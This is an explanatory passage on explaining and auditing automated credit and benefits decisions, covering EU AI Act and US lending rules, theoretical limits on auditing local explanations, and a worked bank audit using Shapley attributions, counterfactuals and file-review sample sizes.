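The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes both kinds of duty for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score credit, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. The instructions must also cover the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. For individual decisions, the European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets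 a person whom a decision significantly affects demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Neither article has practical effect yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the core rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't postpone Article 86, but the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), held when the postponement was still a proposal, pointed out that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, nobody has to give the explanations that Article 86 requires. This still holds because the final law postponed the same classification rules.

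| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | One automated decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | The system and its output | Applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | One decision | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
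| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The applicant | One refusal of credit | In force |

Even in December 2027, the AI Act will not cover every system in use. For systems put on the market before the start date, the new duties apply only after a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Critics cited in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* argue that the delay risks weakening the law.

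In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse-action notice stating the specific principal reasons or the applicant's right to request them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in a circular that using complex algorithms doesn't excuse lenders from this duty. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, notes that the CFPB did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The withdrawal didn't change the statute or the regulation that impose the duty.

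The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons for a refusal based on a points score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those at or just above the pass mark. In a model that only adds up points, these shortfalls are interventional Shapley attributions with two different sets of reference data, and the two sets can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of credit history and 20 for existing debt. If all applicants average 25 and 28, credit history is the main reason, with a shortfall of 15 against 8. If those at or just above the pass mark average 15 and 32, debt is the main reason, with a shortfall of 12 against 5.

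### Checking an explanation from outside

The Austrian court that referred the Dun & Bradstreet case suspected that the agency's information was false, and asked what the customer would need to check it. The court's expert had proposed giving her at least the data the agency processed, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could test whether the explanation was accurate.

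The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Customers might instead pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases this would take. They study explanations that give a region around a person and a simple rule that should match the model within it. For example, a bank might explain a refusal by saying that it refuses everyone with an income below €20,000 and more than three late payments. An explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model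 disagree.

The auditor has to estimate the share of explanations whose error exceeds a chosen limit $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this measure because an average error could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The mean absolute attribution has the same weakness.

To test one explanation, the auditor needs the decisions of other people in its region. If the region contains 1 in 100 applicants, a pool of 10,000 decisions includes about 100 of them. If it contains 1 in 10,000, the pool includes about one, and a single decision reveals almost nothing about the error. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be the inaccuracies the auditor will tolerate in the limit and in the final estimate. The main theorem states that, for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations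 for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least one third if the number of cases is at most

$$\frac{c_0}{\tau}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1-c_1\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the larger of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, each with only a few people. The proof rules this out by constructing models for which a handful of cases from a region carries no information at all about which model is in use.

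A second theorem gives a method that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The method splits the cases into two parts and uses one part to test the explanations given for the other. Even this number can be large. With regions of at least 1% of the population, a limit of 10% and a tolerance of a tenth of that limit, the second term is already one million. The auditor has to distinguish error rates of about 9% and 11% within each region, which requires many people per region.

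The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with cases that lie on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. If a case on the outer sphere is explained by a linear rule that applies within a ball, then either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They think explanations that state their regions explicitly can be audited for tabular data with few features, which some credit models use. For complex models with many features, they conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model.

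The theorems don't cover Shapley attributions, because an attribution doesn't define a region or a rule that should hold within it. This makes attributions harder to contradict and no easier to verify. Suppose an applicant's score is 15 points above average, with 12 points due to postcode and 3 due to income. If the bank swaps the two numbers in its report, they still add up to 15, so the false attributions satisfy efficiency. To detect the swap, the auditor has to run the model on the reference data.

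### When explanations reduce the work

Explanations can also make an audit much faster. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves this for the narrower question of whether a model's decision ever depends on one particular feature, such as postcode. The company keeps the model secret, but the auditor can submit any case and receives the decision and an explanation.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in postcode. If a share $\epsilon$ of all such pairs receive different decisions, the auditor needs about $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs to find at least one such pair with probability $1-\delta$. This number doesn't depend on the type of model.

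For a linear model, an auditor can do this with a single query for a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest altered case that receives the opposite decision. The shortest path to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the counterfactual changes the postcode if and only if the model uses it.

Other explanations help less in the worst case. An anchor is a region in which the decision stays the same. The provider can choose anchors that are true but add nothing to what the decision already reveals, and the auditor then needs about as many queries as without them. If the model is a decision tree and each explanation lists the questions on the path to the decision, the number of queries the auditor needs to find out whether the tree uses a feature is proportional to the size of the tree. In experiments on standard datasets, Yadav and colleagues found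 that typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries, and that trees needed far fewer queries than the worst case.

These results are compatible with those of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg because the auditors are in different positions. In *XAudit*, the auditor chooses the cases, knows what type of model the company uses, and can trust its answers. In the other paper, the auditor receives random cases and must check whether the explanations are true.

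The single-query result depends heavily on trusting that the counterfactual returned is the closest one. Suppose a linear credit model gives income a weight of 3 and postcode a weight of 1, with both on the same scale. A dishonest bank could return a counterfactual that changes only the income. This altered case does get the opposite decision, so submitting it to the model would not expose the bank, but it is about 5% further away than the closest one. An auditor who suspects this should go back to changing the postcode directly.

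### Auditing one bank's refusals

The rest of this section assumes that the auditor can run the model and see the bank's records. The bank in our example uses court judgments for debt in its model and receives 100,000 applications a year. In 2,000 of them, a judgment raises the predicted risk by 40 percentage points, and the bank refuses all of these applicants, whom it would have approved without the judgment.

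Suppose that in 100 of these cases the judgment is against somebody else with the same name. Nobody at the bank knows this. These wrongful refusals make up one in 1,000 decisions, and the audit should find them.

The auditor first defines which decisions count as harmful, before looking at any results. Here, these could be refusals based on a false record, or refusals that would have been approvals for a member of another ethnic group. A hospital might count discharging a patient who still needs care, and a benefits office might count investigating an honest claimant. The definition determines what the audit measures, so if the harm is a refusal, the auditor should examine refusals as well as scores.

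Next, the auditor computes each person's attributions and stores them with the inputs, the score, the decision and the version of the model. For 100,000 applicants and 20 features, the attributions take up about 16 megabytes, so there is little reason to keep only the averages. With these records, the auditor can investigate a later complaint using the model that made the decision.

The tails of the attributions already show signs of the problem. In the chart, court judgments (0.018) rank below the length of the loan (0.020). But if the auditor counts the people whose risk each feature moved by at least 10 percentage points, there are 2,000 for court judgments and none for the length of the loan. This count detects large effects on few people, including effects inside a subgroup that the auditor thought to examine. It doesn't show whether an effect is justified, and 1,900 of the 2,000 judgments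 are genuine.

A search can find subgroups that the auditor did not think of. Suppose 60 of the 100 mistaken judgments are recorded against members of one ethnic group, which makes up 5% of applicants, because many of its members share a few surnames. If genuine judgments are equally common in every group, 155 of the group's 5,000 members have a judgment on file, or 3.1%, compared with 1.9% of everyone else. A search for groups with unusual attributions could detect this difference.

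The search will also turn up groups that differ only by chance. Among 1,000 subgroups with no real difference, about 50 would show a significant one at the 5% level. The auditor should therefore choose a short list of groups from one part of the data and test them on another part. If the list has ten groups and each is tested at the 0.5% level, the chance of confirming any false difference is at most 5%. A confirmed difference still needs an explanation, since the group could have more debts.

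### Changing the inputs and measuring the errors

To find out which refusals depend on the judgment, the auditor removes it from each file and runs the model again. All 2,000 refusals become approvals. This result is direct evidence about individual decisions and is close to what the Court of Justice suggested telling the person.

Changing one feature at a time can miss a dependence. If a bank refuses anyone with either a judgment or a bankruptcy, removing one of them makes no difference to an applicant who has both. The auditor should therefore also change features in pairs. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs. To test for discrimination through a proxy, the auditor has to change the proxy, because changing only the ethnicity on file would have no effect at the bank that approves everyone in the north of the city. The altered cases should also resemble real people.

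This step would not reveal the mistaken judgments either. The model responds in the same way to a true record and a false one.

Calculating error rates by group requires knowing outcomes, but the people a system harms are often those whose outcomes nobody observes. The bank can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A benefits office that investigates only the claims its model flags learns little about the others. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, and the office could investigate a few unflagged claims chosen at random. This costs money, but without it an auditor can measure errors only among the applicants the bank approved and the claims the office investigated.

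Small groups also need large samples. To estimate an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 384 people with known outcomes. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 19,200 people to include that many from the group, so sampling each group separately is more efficient.

Comparing ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, to which EU law gives special protection. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed providers and deployers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not achieve the aim, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't oblige anyone to check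 for bias.

### Repeating the analysis

The auditor should repeat the calculation with other random seeds and reference samples, since explanations of the same prediction can vary between runs. If features keep swapping ranks between runs, their order isn't meaningful. In the bank's case, the 2,000 large attributions would recur with any ordinary sample of applicants but disappear if the reference data contained only people with judgments. Retraining with other seeds shows how typical the model is, but doesn't justify a decision the actual model has already made.

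Different explanation methods may also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and others, who compared six attribution methods and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this need not indicate an error, because the methods compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking three things before reporting a disagreement:

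1. Both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs into the same features.
2. They use the same value function and the same reference data.
3. The approximation error of each is known from a longer and more accurate run.

For example, if an auditor explains the probability of default with one method and the decision with another, the first check accounts for the difference and there is nothing to investigate.

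### Reading the files

In the example, somebody can find the mistaken judgments only by comparing the bank's data with the original court records, because the model, the attributions and the changed inputs are all based on the bank's data. A reviewer who reads the file can see that the judgment names a person with a different date of birth.

The number of files to review follows from a short calculation. If a failure affects a share $p$ of decisions, the probability that $n$ random cases include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

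$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.001$, the result is 2,995. The formula $3/p$ is a good approximation and has the same form as the number of random pairs in *XAudit*.

| Share of decisions affected | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Cases for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

One case may not be enough to recognise a pattern. If a failure affects 1 in 1,000 cases, the auditor needs about 9,150 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least five times. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the auditor needs 5,990 cases for the same chance of finding one.

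At ten minutes per file, 2,995 cases take about 500 hours to review. The attributions can shorten this considerably. All 100 mistaken cases in the bank's data are among the 2,000 refusals with a large attribution for court judgments. Since 5% of these refusals are mistaken, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistaken case.

However, sampling only where attributions are large would miss failures that don't produce a large attribution. For example, if the bank's system had lost an applicant's proof of income and treated the income as average, income might receive an attribution near zero. The auditor should review some files chosen at random from all decisions and others from the suspicious groups, and report the two samples separately, because only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common failures are overall.

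If an auditor reviews 2,995 random cases and finds no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that makes a million decisions a year could still have nearly 1,000 failures a year at that rate. If the auditor reviews only 500 cases and finds no failures, the upper limit is about 0.6%, or about 6,000 failures a year.

### What the audit report should state

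Another analyst can't reproduce or interpret an importance ranking without knowing how the auditor computed it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions of single predictions. They accept that attributions change with the reference data, but fault researchers who don't state which reference they used or who present the result as the only correct one. For models of tabular data, they recommend reporting interventional attributions by default and discussing conditional ones where features have a meaningful structural link.

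For a Shapley audit of the kind described here, the report should include at least:

- the version of the model and the output it explains, such as a probability, a score or a decision;
- the value function, and the source, date and size of the reference data;
- how the analyst coded and grouped the features;
- whose predictions the summary covers, and which formula combines them;
- whether the attributions are exact, and if not, how many sets of features the software sampled and how much the results varied between runs;
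- which subgroups the auditor searched, and which differences held up on new data;
- how many files people reviewed, how they selected them, and what they found.

The last two items matter most to a reader who wants to know what the audit could have missed. A list of confirmed subgroups supports different conclusions depending on whether the auditor examined ten candidates or ten thousand.

### Reasons to keep the bar chart

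An audit can also include a global chart, and one good reason to include it is speed. At the 0.08 seconds per prediction that Lundberg and colleagues measured for a large tree model, explaining the predictions for 10,000 people takes about 13 minutes. Reviewing the same number of files by hand would take more than 1,600 hours. But the usual chart is an average of individual attributions, so an auditor who has computed the chart has already computed the attributions behind it. The time saved is therefore a reason to keep using the attributions after the chart is ready.

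A better argument for the chart itself is that a bank's board can't read 100,000 explanations but can read ten bars in a minute. Developers interviewed by Okeson and colleagues used such rankings to explain models to coworkers and to check that the top features made sense.

The chart can also reveal serious errors. Suppose a developer accidentally includes a column that records whether the bank sent the account to debt collectors. This column predicts default almost perfectly in the training data, so the model relies on it and its bar is by far the longest. Anyone who knows lending will see the mistake, since the bank can't have this information when a person applies. To catch it, the auditor has to compute the chart from the historical data. The column is always empty for new applicants, so its bar has length zero if both the explained cases and the reference data come from them.

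There is little evidence from real systems. Published accounts mostly describe checks by a model's own developers or studies of a copy, rather than outside audits of a lender or public authority. Bhatt and colleagues' interviews don't include a count of the faults that the lender's risk analysts found or missed. Herbinger and colleagues' results come from an imitation of COMPAS and may not hold for the original. In Okeson and colleagues' study, the clue to the faulty blood pressure readings came from a ranking other than the usual one. None of these studies compared the importance chart with an independent review of cases, the test that would show how many harmful decisions the chart misses.

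Until such evidence exists, an auditor can make the chart safer by also printing beside each bar the number of decisions that change when that feature changes. Suppose 150 of the bank's applicants are so close to the cut-off that a different loan length would reverse the decision on their application. The auditor would then print 150 beside the bar for loan length.

| Feature | Mean absolute attribution | Decisions that change |
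|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 150 |
| Court judgment | 0.018 | 2,000 |

A board that saw only the bars would focus on the length of the loan. The second column gives the auditor a reason to pull the files on court judgments, which contain the 100 mistaken records.
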